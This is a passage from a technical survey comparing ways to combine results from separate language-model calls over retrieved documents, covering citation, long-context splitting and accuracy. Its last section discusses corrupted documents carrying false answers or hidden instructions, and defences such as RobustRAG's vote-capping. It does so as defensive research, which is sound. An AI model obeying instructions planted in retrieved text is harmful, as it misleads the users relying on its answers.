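Code can shorten the table by grouping equal answers. If ten calls return "28 March 2004" and an eleventh returns "29 March 2004", the program prints two dates, the first with ten labels and the second with one. Counting the labels is a form of voting, which can also limit the damage from a corrupted document.

The hard part is deciding which answers are the same. Dates and amounts are easy to compare if every call returns them in a fixed format. Names need a list of aliases, so that the program treats "DR Congo" and "Democratic Republic of the Congo" as the same answer. Other answers overlap without being the same, such as "iPhone" and "iPhone 15". A program that merges too little lists the same answer twice, each time with only some of its sources, and one that merges too much produces citations to documents that state a slightly different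 fact.

### Checking candidates across passages

Grouping doesn't remove wrong answers. *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on questions with many correct answers, such as which films Stephen King wrote. For each question, two Llama 3.1 models read 200 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each, either all in one prompt or one per call. With one passage per call, code kept every answer that any call returned. The paper's own method, RI2VER, then checks those answers against further passages.

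| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, joint prompt | 26.6% | 37.8% | 28.1% |
| 8 billion, isolated calls, all answers kept | 10.2% | 69.5% | 16.3% |
| 8 billion, RI2VER | 31.4% | 60.2% | 36.3% |
| 70 billion, joint prompt | 32.8% | 37.2% | 33.6% |
| 70 billion, isolated calls, all answers kept | 27.8% | 66.5% | 35.4% |
| 70 billion, RI2VER | 37.2% | 58.9% | 40.7% |

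These figures come from the QAMPARI test set and concern the answers, not the citations. Precision is the share of returned answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the system returned. Only about 72.5% of the correct answers appeared in the 200 passages, so in isolated calls the smaller model found nearly everything it could. But about nine in ten of its answers were wrong. For example, when asked which film Paul Heller produced, it returned a different producer's film because that was the one in the passage.

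RI2VER removes wrong answers by splitting the question into facts to check. For example, to find who worked at both the Curtis Institute of Music and the Juilliard School, it checks whether each candidate is a person, worked at Curtis and worked at Juilliard. For each workplace, it searches the retrieved passages again with the candidate's name. A model then reads the original passage and the new one together and answers true or false. A candidate must pass every check to stay on the list.

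One candidate is Renée Longy. The passage that produced her name places her at Juilliard but mentions Curtis only in connection with a colleague, so the check needs a second passage. Because the program selected both passages, it can cite them without asking a model for the source. But the model can still answer "true" from parametric memory rather than from the passages, and Chen and colleagues did not score citations.

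The same approach could work for the coup question. RI2VER's isolated calls return answers that a passage supports fully or partially, so document [4] could yield "28 March 2004" instead of "not found". The check could then fetch [2] to confirm that Kinshasa is the capital. The approach would not help if the passage with the answer had no visible connection to the question, since no call would return that answer.

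Most of the improvement came from checking the separate facts. Without those checks, the smaller model's F1 score fell by 8.7 points on simple questions and 24.1 on questions that combine two conditions. Fetching one extra passage per fact worked better than fetching none or several.

The checks also removed some correct answers. Chen and colleagues examined 100 of them and found that for 83, the passages lacked enough evidence and the model had relied on partial evidence or its memory. Removing these answers lowers recall, but a system meant to give a source for every answer should not return them. The precision figures are too low. Of 100 answers that passed the checks but were marked wrong, only 38 were actually wrong. The others were missing from the answer key, or were more or less specific than the answer listed there.

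### Letting a model write the result

For a summary or an explanation, the merge step is usually another model call. This puts all the findings in one prompt, and the model has to match each label to the right sentence. The invented source "30-pl" returned this way in LangChain's map-reduce example. SPD-RAG's final model also writes from all its agents' reports at once.

*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) presents CAMS, a summariser that limits this risk. A model reads each document separately and lists its claims, each with a word-for-word quote. Code then searches the document for each quote and drops the claim if it finds no close match. CAMS groups claims from different documents that mean the same thing and gives each group an identifier. A classifier confirms that grouped claims imply each other, because a similarity measure alone would put "30 killed" and "47 killed" together.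 The classifier also marks groups that contradict each other.

In an example about a drug recall, the groups include:

```
g4    The recall was Class I, the most serious level    documents 1, 2, 5
g9    The impurity came from an outside supplier        document 2
g12   The contamination came from the firm's own plant  document 4
      (contradicts g9)
g17   Patients should ask a doctor before stopping      document 1
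```

After selecting the most important groups, a model writes the summary and must end every sentence with the identifiers of the groups it used. A sentence marked g4 therefore has three sources. A last check compares each sentence with the source text behind its identifiers, and the program repairs or drops any that fail. When a model summarised the same articles from a single prompt, it gave only the supplier explanation and cited only document 2, which lacked the advice to patients.

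Every sentence in a CAMS summary leads to at least one real passage from a source, however badly the models perform, because the program stores the link between each identifier and its quotes. This guarantee is weaker than the one from an isolated call because the writing model still chooses the identifiers. It can write a sentence from g9 and mark it g12. The citation would then lead to a real quote in the wrong document, and only the last check could catch the mistake. Without that check, citation precision fell from 84% to 77%.

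CAMS improved most on statements that need several sources. Guan took 450 statements from human-written summaries, each with evidence in at least two documents, and had the systems find that evidence. CAMS found 64% of it, compared with 38% for *Attribute First, then Generate*, an earlier system that selects source passages before writing. Without the grouping step, CAMS found 31%. Precision also rose, from 61% to 75%, so the gain did not come from citing everything. A control that added the second-best document to every citation found 57% of the evidence, but with only 55% precision.

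This test supplied the statements, so it measured how well the systems locate evidence for a given text, not how well they cite their own writing. The sets of articles were also small, averaging 2.8 documents of about 430 words. With hundreds of documents, the program would have to group far more claims and could make more mistakes.

Guan lists five kinds of error that can remain although every citation leads to real text:

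| Error | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| The claim misreads its quote | 10% of claims, or 6% after filtering |
| A name, time or place added to make the claim clear is wrong | 12% |
| The program finds the quote's words in the wrong part of the document | 4% |
| A group combines claims that differ in meaning | 3% |
| The classifier misjudges whether a text supports or contradicts a claim | 19% of the contradictions it reported were false, and it missed 35% of real ones |

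The last row covers only contradictions, so it doesn't show how often the check on finished sentences fails. Human judges found that the cited text fully supported 89% of CAMS's claims, compared with 82% for *Attribute First, then Generate* and 68% for a model that wrote and cited from one prompt.

Guan also tested whether the order of writing and citing matters. A second version of CAMS used the same claims and groups, but wrote the summary without identifiers and searched for sources afterwards. Its citation precision was 79%, compared with 84% for the normal version. Guan considers this difference small and concludes that the benefit of attaching sources before writing is the guarantee, not accuracy. In the second version, 11% of sentences had no citation, and the rest had fewer sources each because the search tended to return only the best-matching group.

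CAMS costs about eight times as much as a single call and takes 75 seconds per summary instead of 10. With its short quotes, human judges needed 9 seconds to check a claim, compared with 31 seconds when the citation led to a whole passage. The extra cost therefore makes sense mainly for summaries that someone will check.

### Do independent agents multiply errors?

A merge step that only collects findings cannot correct them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while agents under a coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. The first figure does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers, so it is a weaker argument against isolated calls than it may appear.

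Kim and colleagues' figures for independent agents (17.2) and coordinated agents are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures create, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. In their statistical model, this measure had no significant effect of its own on performance (p = 0.66). The figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because the study's single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks and no system could fail even twice as often. The independent agents failed 63.0%, or 1.18 times as many, and the coordinated agents failed 53.7%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites both figures alongside a proof that n independent workers can multiply the probability of failure by at most n. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used no more than four agents, so 17.2 could not be a ratio of that kind.

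The tasks were also quite unlike reading one document per call. Agents browsed the web, repaired software and planned how to craft objects in Minecraft, usually over many steps. The merge step placed the independent agents' outputs one after another without comparing them. Independent agents did 57% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but 70% worse on Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last.

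The study's breakdown of errors is more useful for designing a merge step. The rate of logical contradictions was 16.8% with independent agents and 9.1% when a coordinator checked their work. The difference supports comparing findings before presenting them, although it doesn't show how much a coordinator would help with documents.

### Joining the probabilities

A system can also join the documents before it has settled on an answer. RAG-Sequence, from Lewis and colleagues, adds up the documents' weighted probabilities once, for a complete answer. Their other design, RAG-Token, does so at every token. With x for the question, z for one of the top retrieved documents and yᵢ for the answer's i-th token, the formulas are:

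RAG-Sequence: p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · Π_i p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

RAG-Token: p(y | x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z | x) · p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token differ only in the order of the sum and the product, but that order determines whether an answer can draw on two documents. Suppose the output has to name two Hemingway novels, and two equally weighted documents each describe a different one. Suppose also that each title is one token, and that each document gives its own title a probability of 0.9 and the other title 0.1. RAG-Sequence gives the full output a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because one document has to supply both titles. RAG-Token gives each title 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the full output gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

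The two designs performed almost equally on short answers. On one set of real search questions, RAG-Sequence answered 44.5% correctly and RAG-Token answered 44.1%. RAG-Token did better at writing *Jeopardy!* quiz show clues, which often contain two facts.

RAG-Sequence works like a weighted vote. Suppose the top document has a weight of 0.4 and supports 29 March, while two others have weights of 0.3 each and support 28 March. If the model, reading each document separately, gives the date it supports a probability of 0.9 and the other date 0.1, the total is 0.58 for 28 March and 0.42 for 29 March. The program can also calculate how much each document contributed to the total for 28 March, here about 7%, 47% and 47%. It could cite the two main contributors without asking the model to write a citation.

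These shares do not prove which document an answer came from, because a model that learned the answer in training will give it a high probability whichever document is in the prompt. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, the document about *The Sun Also Rises* dominated when RAG-Token generated "Sun", but the documents' shares became nearly equal after the first token of the title. A model given "The Sun" and no documents could still complete the title. A share close to the document's retrieval weight is therefore weak evidence that the document influenced the answer.

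Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, applied a similar idea to newer models. Their method, PCED, runs the model on each document separately, and once with no document. At every step, it scores each possible token v under each document k:

score = (1 + β) · s_k(v) − β · s₀(v) + γ · log r_k

Here s_k(v) is the model's score for token v with document k, s₀(v) is its score with no document, and r_k is the document's relevance. The settings β and γ control the strength of the adjustments. Subtracting s₀(v) favours tokens that the document makes more likely over tokens the model would produce anyway. PCED picks the token with the highest score under any document, adds it to the answer, and continues every run from the same text.

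Corallo and Papotti tested it with 90 documents per question. These are the results for a Mistral model:

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Natural Questions | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint prompting | 64 | 28 | 76 | 74 |
| Separate summaries, then one call | 56 | 26 | 62 | 85 |
| PCED | 66 | 34 | 81 | 71 |

PCED did at least as well as joint prompting on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, even though reading documents separately should work badly for their multi-hop questions. The comparison with separate summaries is less fair, because the prompt for those summaries did not include the question. The summaries still did best on QAMPARI's questions with many answers.

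Picking the highest score helped on multi-hop questions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PCED scored 64 on HotpotQA, compared with 56 for a weighted average of the documents' probabilities and 46 for a weighted product. Corallo and Papotti suggest that picking the highest score lets different documents supply successive parts of an answer without having to agree.

The documents can influence each other only through the text the model has already written. In the coup question, the model could write "Kinshasa" from [2] and then take the date from [4]. If the prompt asks only for a date, the capital never appears in the shared text, so the run with [4] has to rely on the model's memory for it. A program could record which document's run supplied each token, but, as with follow-up rounds, it would need to cite both [2] and [4] for the date. Corallo and Papotti evaluated answers but did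 not evaluate citations. PCED also needs the model's scores for every possible token, which commercial services generally do not provide.

### Joining inside the model

The last option is to process the documents separately but let the model use all of them when it writes. Izacard and Grave introduced this design, Fusion-in-Decoder, in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020). The model's encoder reads the question with one passage at a time. The decoder then attends to all the encoded passages together as it generates the answer.

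Fusion-in-Decoder can do better than isolated calls followed by a check. In Chen and colleagues' QAMPARI tests, it used versions of T5 (an older, smaller model) trained for the task and reached an F1 score of 30.2%, compared with 24.9% for RI2VER with a T5 reader.

Most current language models have no separate encoder, but they keep a KV cache of intermediate results for each token they read. A system can create a cache for each document in advance and combine the caches when a question arrives. This saves time, but each document's cache contains no information from the other documents.

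Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CacheWeave*, measured the cost on 2WikiMultihopQA with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| How the model read the documents | Score |
|---|---|
| Together, in the normal way | 80.0 |
| Separately, without special training | 2.5 |
| Separately, then 20% of tokens processed again with access to earlier documents | 59.5 to 64.5 |
| Separately, after training for this kind of input | 71.8 |

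Training raised the score on multi-hop questions from 2.5 to 71.8 while the documents were still processed separately. Most of the loss therefore came from giving the model a kind of input it had not learned to use. The remaining loss of 8.2 points is a better estimate of the effect of the missing connections between documents, though further training might reduce that too.

Researchers disagree about which questions models answer worse with separate caches. *Kamera* (2026), which tested images and documents, reports a gap only where the answer depends on connecting separate pieces of the input. But Pan and colleagues also asked models to list every value of one item scattered across 2 to 12 pieces of text. Isolated calls could handle this easily, since each would return the values in its own piece. Even after training, Qwen3 scored 36.9 points lower with separate caches than with normal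 reading, so separate caches can also fail on questions that can be answered one piece at a time.

The type of training also matters. *KVShareArena* (2026) found that one published training recipe damaged some models' ability to read documents together in the normal way. Scores on multi-hop questions fell by 0.17 to 0.39 in three of the five models. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026) avoided most of this damage by training the model to imitate its own behaviour when reading normally, and reports nearly equal performance whether the model reads documents separately or together. Pan and colleagues used similar training and still found losses of up to 13.8% on multi-hop questions with Qwen3. They reduced the losses by training a selector to choose 5% of the tokens to reprocess. The loss then averaged 1.6% across three models and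 four tasks, with a maximum of 8.3%.

Methods that need no training are still much weaker in some tests. *KVShareArena* found that one of them, APE, improved multi-hop answers on all five models. But in Corallo and Papotti's experiment with Mistral, APE scored 27 on HotpotQA, compared with 64 for joint prompting.

These designs save computing time but do not make citations more reliable. With Gemma4-12B and 24,000 tokens of documents, Pan and colleagues' system produced its first token up to 16.1 times sooner than normal reading. Each document's cache has known boundaries, but the model uses all the caches for the answer, so no fixed rule can identify the source. *FiD-Light* (2022), a faster version of Fusion-in-Decoder, trains the model to output the numbers of its source passages along with the answer. It treats finding those passages as a separate task alongside writing, so the model is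 again predicting the citation.

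## Long prompts and distracting text: when splitting raises accuracy

Merging findings from separate calls can lose information that a joint prompt would keep. Separate calls can still give more accurate answers, because each prompt is shorter and contains no distracting text from other documents. These two advantages are easy to confuse, since adding distracting text also makes a prompt longer.

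### More documents at the same length

In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the total length fixed. They used 2,417 multi-hop questions from MuSiQue, each with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs. They randomly removed paragraphs that weren't needed to answer the question, leaving 15, 10 or 8, and finally only the needed ones. Each time, they extended the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia pages to restore the prompt's original length. The needed facts stayed in similar positions.

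Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 did better with fewer documents. Scores typically improved by 5% to 10%, and by less for the smaller versions of each model. Qwen2 scored about the same regardless of the number of documents. Length can't explain the improvement, but the test changed the kind of filler as well as the number of documents. Extra text from a page needed to answer the question may be less misleading than text from a different page on a similar subject.

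Another of their tests supports this explanation. When the distractors were random Wikipedia paragraphs, the larger models did better as their number rose. *MUDDLE* (2026) also cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents improved answers. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from documents that resemble the evidence, which a search is most likely to return.

In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), adding a single distractor lowered answer quality by 13.5% on MuSiQue questions that need three facts and by 14.4% on those that need four. A second distractor lowered it further. MuSiQue's paragraphs are short, so the extra length can hardly explain the drop.

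Separate calls keep distractors away from the document with the answer, but they would split up the facts that a model must combine to answer MuSiQue questions. For such questions, it is better to remove the distractors and keep the needed documents together. Levy and colleagues did this without adding any filler, and scores were much higher than in their main tests. However, they knew which documents to keep, which a real system would have to guess.

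### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the effect of prompt length by putting filler between the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end. In a separate test, they asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question, to check that it could still find them. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B copied both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on those questions was 24.2% lower than with short prompts.

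Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank spaces. One problem gave x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and the model had to find x3. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly computed x2 as 100, but then output that x3 could not be found because the value of x2 was missing. Du and colleagues saw a similar drop when they blocked the model from attending to the filler, and also when they moved the evidence to just before the question.

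The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o. With 30,000 spaces, the model lost 7 points on school mathematics problems and at most about 3 on the other three tasks.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy that keeps all the evidence together. The model first copies the relevant text out of the long prompt, then answers from a new, short prompt that contains only that text. This improved GPT-4o's scores on a set of long-prompt tests by up to 4%. Because the model reads all the documents in one call, a program can't tell from the call alone which document the copied text came from, but it could search the documents for that text, as in the quote check.

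### Three sources of loss

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to weigh these gains against the losses from splitting. It expresses the share of a perfect score that a split system keeps as a product of three shares, called fidelities:

ρ_total = ρ_task × ρ_merge × ρ_model

- Task fidelity, ρ_task, is the share that the best possible merge step could reach from perfect findings. It is low when the answer depends on connections that short findings can't carry.
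- Merge fidelity, ρ_merge, is the share of that result that the actual merge step reaches from the same perfect findings.
- Model fidelity, ρ_model, is the share that remains when the calls' real findings, mistakes included, replace the perfect ones.

If the three are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system keeps 68% of a perfect score. Taking the loss L as −log ρ, with natural logarithms, turns the product into a sum:

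L_total = L_task + L_merge + L_model

In the example, the losses are about 0.11, 0.05 and 0.22, which add up to 0.38.

Xu and colleagues describe three regimes. In the trivial regime, all the losses are small and splitting makes little difference. Under the "silo effect", the task loss dominates, so splitting fails no matter how good the model is. Under "brain fog", the model performs so poorly on long prompts that splitting helps despite its drawbacks.

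They also prove that, beyond some length, splitting has a lower total loss than a single call if the single call's loss grows faster than linearly with length. When a program cuts text into pieces of fixed size, the number of pieces grows in proportion to the text's length. The split system's total loss therefore grows at most linearly, provided that each piece adds at most a fixed loss and the task and merge losses also grow at most linearly.

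The proof does not establish where this happens, and the assumption about single calls does not always hold. When GPT-4o mini looked up a value in a long list, its accuracy fell from 86% at 64,000 tokens to 60% at 128,000. Its loss more than tripled, from 0.15 to 0.51, as the length doubled, which fits the assumption. But GPT-4o made no mistakes at either length, so splitting could not reduce its loss. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores about 25%, which keeps the loss below about 1.4 however long the prompt is.

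### A worked example of the crossing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that joint prompting has a loss of 0.01x² and splitting has a loss of 0.03x, where x is the length in units of 10,000 tokens. The losses are equal when x = 3, so splitting is better above 30,000 tokens.

Now suppose the question also depends on links between documents, and that missing them adds a fixed loss of 0.2 to splitting. The crossing is then where 0.01x² = 0.03x + 0.2, which gives x ≈ 6.2, or about 62,000 tokens. The table converts the losses back into the share of a perfect score that each method keeps:

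| Length in tokens | Joint prompting | Splitting | Splitting, with missed links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 79% |
| 30,000 | 91% | 91% | 75% |
| 60,000 | 70% | 84% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 74% | 61% |

Splitting can be the more accurate method when neither works well. At 62,000 tokens, the two methods tie on questions with missed links, and each scores only about 68% of the maximum.

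The crossing also moves when models improve. If a new model halves the joint loss to 0.005x² and the split losses stay the same, one crossing rises from 30,000 to 60,000 tokens and the other from 62,000 to 100,000. Results from an older model are therefore not enough to decide whether to split documents for a newer one.

### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues tested splitting on six tasks with 128,000 tokens of text each. They cut the text into equal pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, gave each piece to a separate call and had another call merge the results. The table shows the best score across all piece sizes. The scores are out of 100 but use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row.

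| Task | GPT-4o mini, one call | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 3.1 70B, one call | Llama 3.1 70B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 60 | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| Find, say, the second-smallest number | 11 | 55 | 9 | 57 |
| Answer open questions | 23 | 42 | 56 | 63 |
| Answer four-option questions | 31 | 48 | 23 | 46 |
| Summarise a text | 13 | 15 | 19 | 28 |
| Name a hidden character in a dialogue | 19 | 18 | 18 | 17 |

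Splitting helped most on the two artificial tasks, which divide easily into parts. On the number task, both models also beat GPT-4o, which scored 33 when it read the whole list in one call.

Splitting failed on the last task, in which the model reads a script with one character's name hidden and must identify the character. The clues are in how the characters talk to and about each other throughout the script. Llama's score fell to 4 with pieces of 1,000 tokens and came close to its single-call score only with pieces of 64,000 tokens, each about half the script.

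Small pieces also lowered scores on other tasks. Llama scored 44 on the open questions with 1,000-token pieces, compared with 56 in a single call. Systems that send one short passage per call may have the same problem. Repeating 1,000 tokens at each boundary between pieces did not reliably raise scores.

Choosing the best piece size after seeing all the scores makes splitting look better than it would be in practice, though probably only slightly, because Xu and colleagues could usually find a good size by testing each one on only five documents. The prompts may matter more, because a separate model wrote the instructions for the split calls and revised them once after seeing mistakes on practice questions, while the paper describes no such tuning for the single call. GPT-4o and the other models tested also date from 2024, and newer ones read long prompts much better.

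### An early medical test

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A MapReduce Approach to Effectively Utilize Long Context Information*, had already reported that splitting improved results on medical questions. Their system, BriefContext, divides the retrieved documents into groups, extracts relevant information from each group in a separate call and merges the extracts in a final call. They designed it for models that often overlooked information in the middle of a long prompt.

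On a set of multiple-choice questions, BriefContext raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 55.8% to 66.5%. Llama 3 70B, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained between 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points. Three medical experts compared answers to 48 open questions. They preferred BriefContext's answer on 14 questions and the joint prompt's on 6, and the answers to the other 28 were the same. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

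In a smaller test with eight documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 53.3% of the questions correctly from a joint prompt and 59.5% with BriefContext. The four models scored between 66% and 71% when they received only the document with the answer, so splitting recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Some of the remaining loss came from the merge step. When the groups led to different answers, the last call chose the right one in 396 of 530 cases (75%).

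BriefContext compares the results of two search methods and splits the prompt only if they differ greatly. A large difference suggests that the best document may not be near the top. This check caught 93% of the cases in which the document's position caused a problem, but half of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

The problem that BriefContext addressed has since become much smaller, as Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.2 showed.

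### Counting across a long text

Newer models still have trouble with questions that depend on almost every line of a long prompt. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of such questions. In one half of the benchmark, the model receives a long list of short texts, such as phone messages or news items, each with a date and a user number. It might have to say which category of text is most common, or how the mix changed after a certain date. The texts aren't labeled by category, so the model has to classify each one and then count.

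| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Most of the errors came from selecting the right items and counting them, rather than from classifying them. When Bertsch and colleagues added the correct category to every item, the scores of the four models they tested rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. Ordinary code can select and count labelled items perfectly. Bertsch and colleagues note that a system could in theory solve these tasks by classifying each item in a separate call and counting the results with code, but they did not test one.

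Some of the low scores come mostly from unanswered questions rather than misreading. With 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and called many of the rest impossible or impractical. Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions because it reached its output limit while still reasoning. Short calls would avoid both problems, but a model that planned its reasoning better might avoid them too.

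The other half of the benchmark is harder to split. It uses transcripts of a show in which people play *Dungeons & Dragons*, a role-playing game, and asks, for example, how many spells the characters cast. The players may discuss one spell over many turns, return to it much later or change what happened. GPT-5 scored 58.7 with one episode of about 55,000 tokens and 36.5 with three. Letting it search the transcript for relevant lines instead of reading everything lowered its score by 16 points with one episode and 18 with two. For a total count, one call per episode might work better than either method because it would keep each discussion whole, but nobody appears to have tried it on this benchmark.

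### Models that choose their own splits

A program can also leave the splitting to the model. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the long text as a variable in a Python environment. The main model initially receives only basic facts about the text, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code to read parts of the text, split it and send the pieces to further model calls. The code can store and combine the replies, so the main model never has to read them all.

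Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for further calls. On 50 of the *Oolong* counting questions, with 131,000 tokens each, GPT-5 scored 44.0 from a single prompt and 56.0 as a recursive model. When it could write code but not make further calls, it scored 36.0. The recursive version cost 43 cents per question, compared with 14 cents for the single prompt.

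The gain was far larger on questions about pairs of items. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 with a single prompt of 32,000 tokens and 58.0 when run as a recursive model. Separate calls can classify each item, and code can then form the pairs, so no single call needs all the items.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that the recursive version was consistently better across three tasks on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens. In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks and found that recursive models often did worse than a single prompt below 131,000 tokens and better above it. The recursive models did best on structured material such as code and tables, and gained less on questions about documents and dialogues.

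Alizadeh and colleagues also disagree about why the method works. When they repeated the counting test, GPT-5 scored 53.0 with further calls and 50.5 without them. On questions about code and on a search through 1,000 documents, it did better without them. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from handling the text through code. But GPT-5's score without further calls was 14.5 points higher in their counting test than in the original, although both tests used the same kind of system and 50 questions. That difference is larger than the 12-point gain over a single prompt in the original test, so neither test establishes why the method works.

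*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small reproduction, found that recursion can substantially lower scores. It tested two open models on 20 questions per setting. On counting questions with up to about 66,000 tokens, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 from a single prompt and 60.0 as a recursive model. Some of the drop came from formatting errors, as the model sometimes returned program code instead of an answer. DeepSeek v3.2 improved from 0 to 42.1, but it scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so the gain is not good evidence for recursion.

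Recursion also lowered accuracy on an easy task. Both models found a single hidden number every time from one prompt. With recursion, DeepSeek found it 85% of the time, and 70% when the further calls could make calls of their own. The average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds with one prompt to 89 seconds with recursion and 345 seconds with the extra level of calls. In one failure, the model was asked to find "magic numbers" in the text but answered from what it had learned in training, listing 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call the magic numbers of atomic nuclei.

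A recursive model does not automatically provide the source labels that isolated calls do, because it can put text from several documents into one call or combine replies in a way that loses their sources. To keep the labels, the program would have to cut the text only at document boundaries and store each reply with a record of which document went into the call.

### Where the crossing lies now

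The published comparisons do not point to one length at which splitting starts to win:

| Task and model | Length in tokens | One prompt | Split | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, Kimi K2 | 1,000 to 66,000 | 86.6 | 60.0 | Wang |
| Counting, GPT-5 | 131,000 | 44.0 | 56.0 | Zhang, Kraska and Khattab |
| Financial reports and papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200,000 to 250,000 | 68.0 | 58.1 | Akay and colleagues |

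A single prompt scored higher than splitting in the test with the longest texts, although SPD-RAG's weaker document model put splitting at a disadvantage. Length alone therefore does not determine whether splitting raises accuracy.

The type of question seems to matter more. If the answer is a single fact, a strong model may find it at any length that fits in the prompt, so splitting would not raise accuracy. If the answer depends on hundreds of separate items, splitting can help at much shorter lengths, provided code does the counting. If it depends on connections throughout the text, as with the hidden character, splitting may never help. A single prompt is impossible when the documents do not fit into the context window, as in the search through 1,000 documents, which involved 6 to 11 million tokens. The recursive version of GPT-5 answered 91.3% of those questions correctly.

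None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. If such models read long prompts better than the tested models do, the crossing will be at a greater length, as in the worked example, unless they are also better at the separate calls. Developers can find the crossing for their own documents by running both methods on the same questions at several lengths, using the same model and putting equal effort into the prompts for each method. A few dozen questions can reveal a collapse like Llama's on the lookup task, but detecting a difference of a few points takes several hundred.

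## Corrupted, hostile and conflicting documents

Separate calls can also protect an answer from a false or hostile document. Unlike a distractor, which only lacks the answer, a corrupted document contains a wrong answer or a hidden instruction to the model.

In a joint prompt, one corrupted, hostile or conflicting document can change the whole answer, because each token the model generates can depend on every document. Warning the model helps only partly. When Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, told a model to look for contradictions in prompts that included planted documents, the share of answers that endorsed the planted claim fell only from 34% to 24%, even though the model had noted contradictions in its reasoning.

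With one document per call, a bad document can change only its own finding. This protects the final answer only if the merge step limits how much one finding counts. Voting sets such a limit, because each document adds at most one vote. Map-rerank doesn't, because a bad document that produces a score of 100 can decide the answer alone. Merging all the replies in one prompt has a similar weakness, because the model reads the bad reply alongside the good ones.

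### RobustRAG: separate answers, then a count

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a merge step with such a limit. Their system, RobustRAG, groups retrieved passages that are next to each other in the search ranking. The model answers the question from each group separately, or replies "I don't know". By default there are ten passages, each in its own group. Groups of three give the model more text for each answer, but one bad passage then spoils one answer in four instead of one in ten.

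One version of RobustRAG counts keywords, so that "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" support the same answer. It counts each keyword at most once per reply and keeps those that reach a threshold μ. For short answers, with n as the number of replies other than "I don't know", the threshold is:

μ = min(0.2n, 3)

A final call contains the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, but no passages. If nine replies contain "Everest" and a corrupted one contains "Fuji", the threshold is 2, so "Everest" survives and "Fuji" doesn't. But if only five passages yield an answer, the threshold drops to 1 and every keyword survives, including "Fuji".

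The other version adds up the next-token probabilities from each passage, as RAG-Token does but with equal weights. If the top token leads the second by more than a set margin, the program adds it to the answer. Otherwise it uses the token the model predicts without any passages. No probability exceeds 1, so a corrupted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If nine uncorrupted passages give "Everest" a total of 7.2 and "K2" a total of 0.9, one corrupted passage can reduce the lead from 6.3 to no less than 5.3.

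### A vote with ten passages

RobustRAG's guarantee is easiest to explain with a multiple-choice question. Suppose the question asks when a coup took place, the options are 28 and 29 March, and the correct answer is 28 March. Someone gets a corrupted passage into the top ten. It replaces the lowest-ranked passage, leaving nine uncorrupted ones, and adds a vote for 29 March.

| Honest votes for 28 March | Honest votes for 29 March | "I don't know" | Result with the corrupted vote | Is 28 March safe? |
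|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 to 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 to 3 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 to 1 | No |

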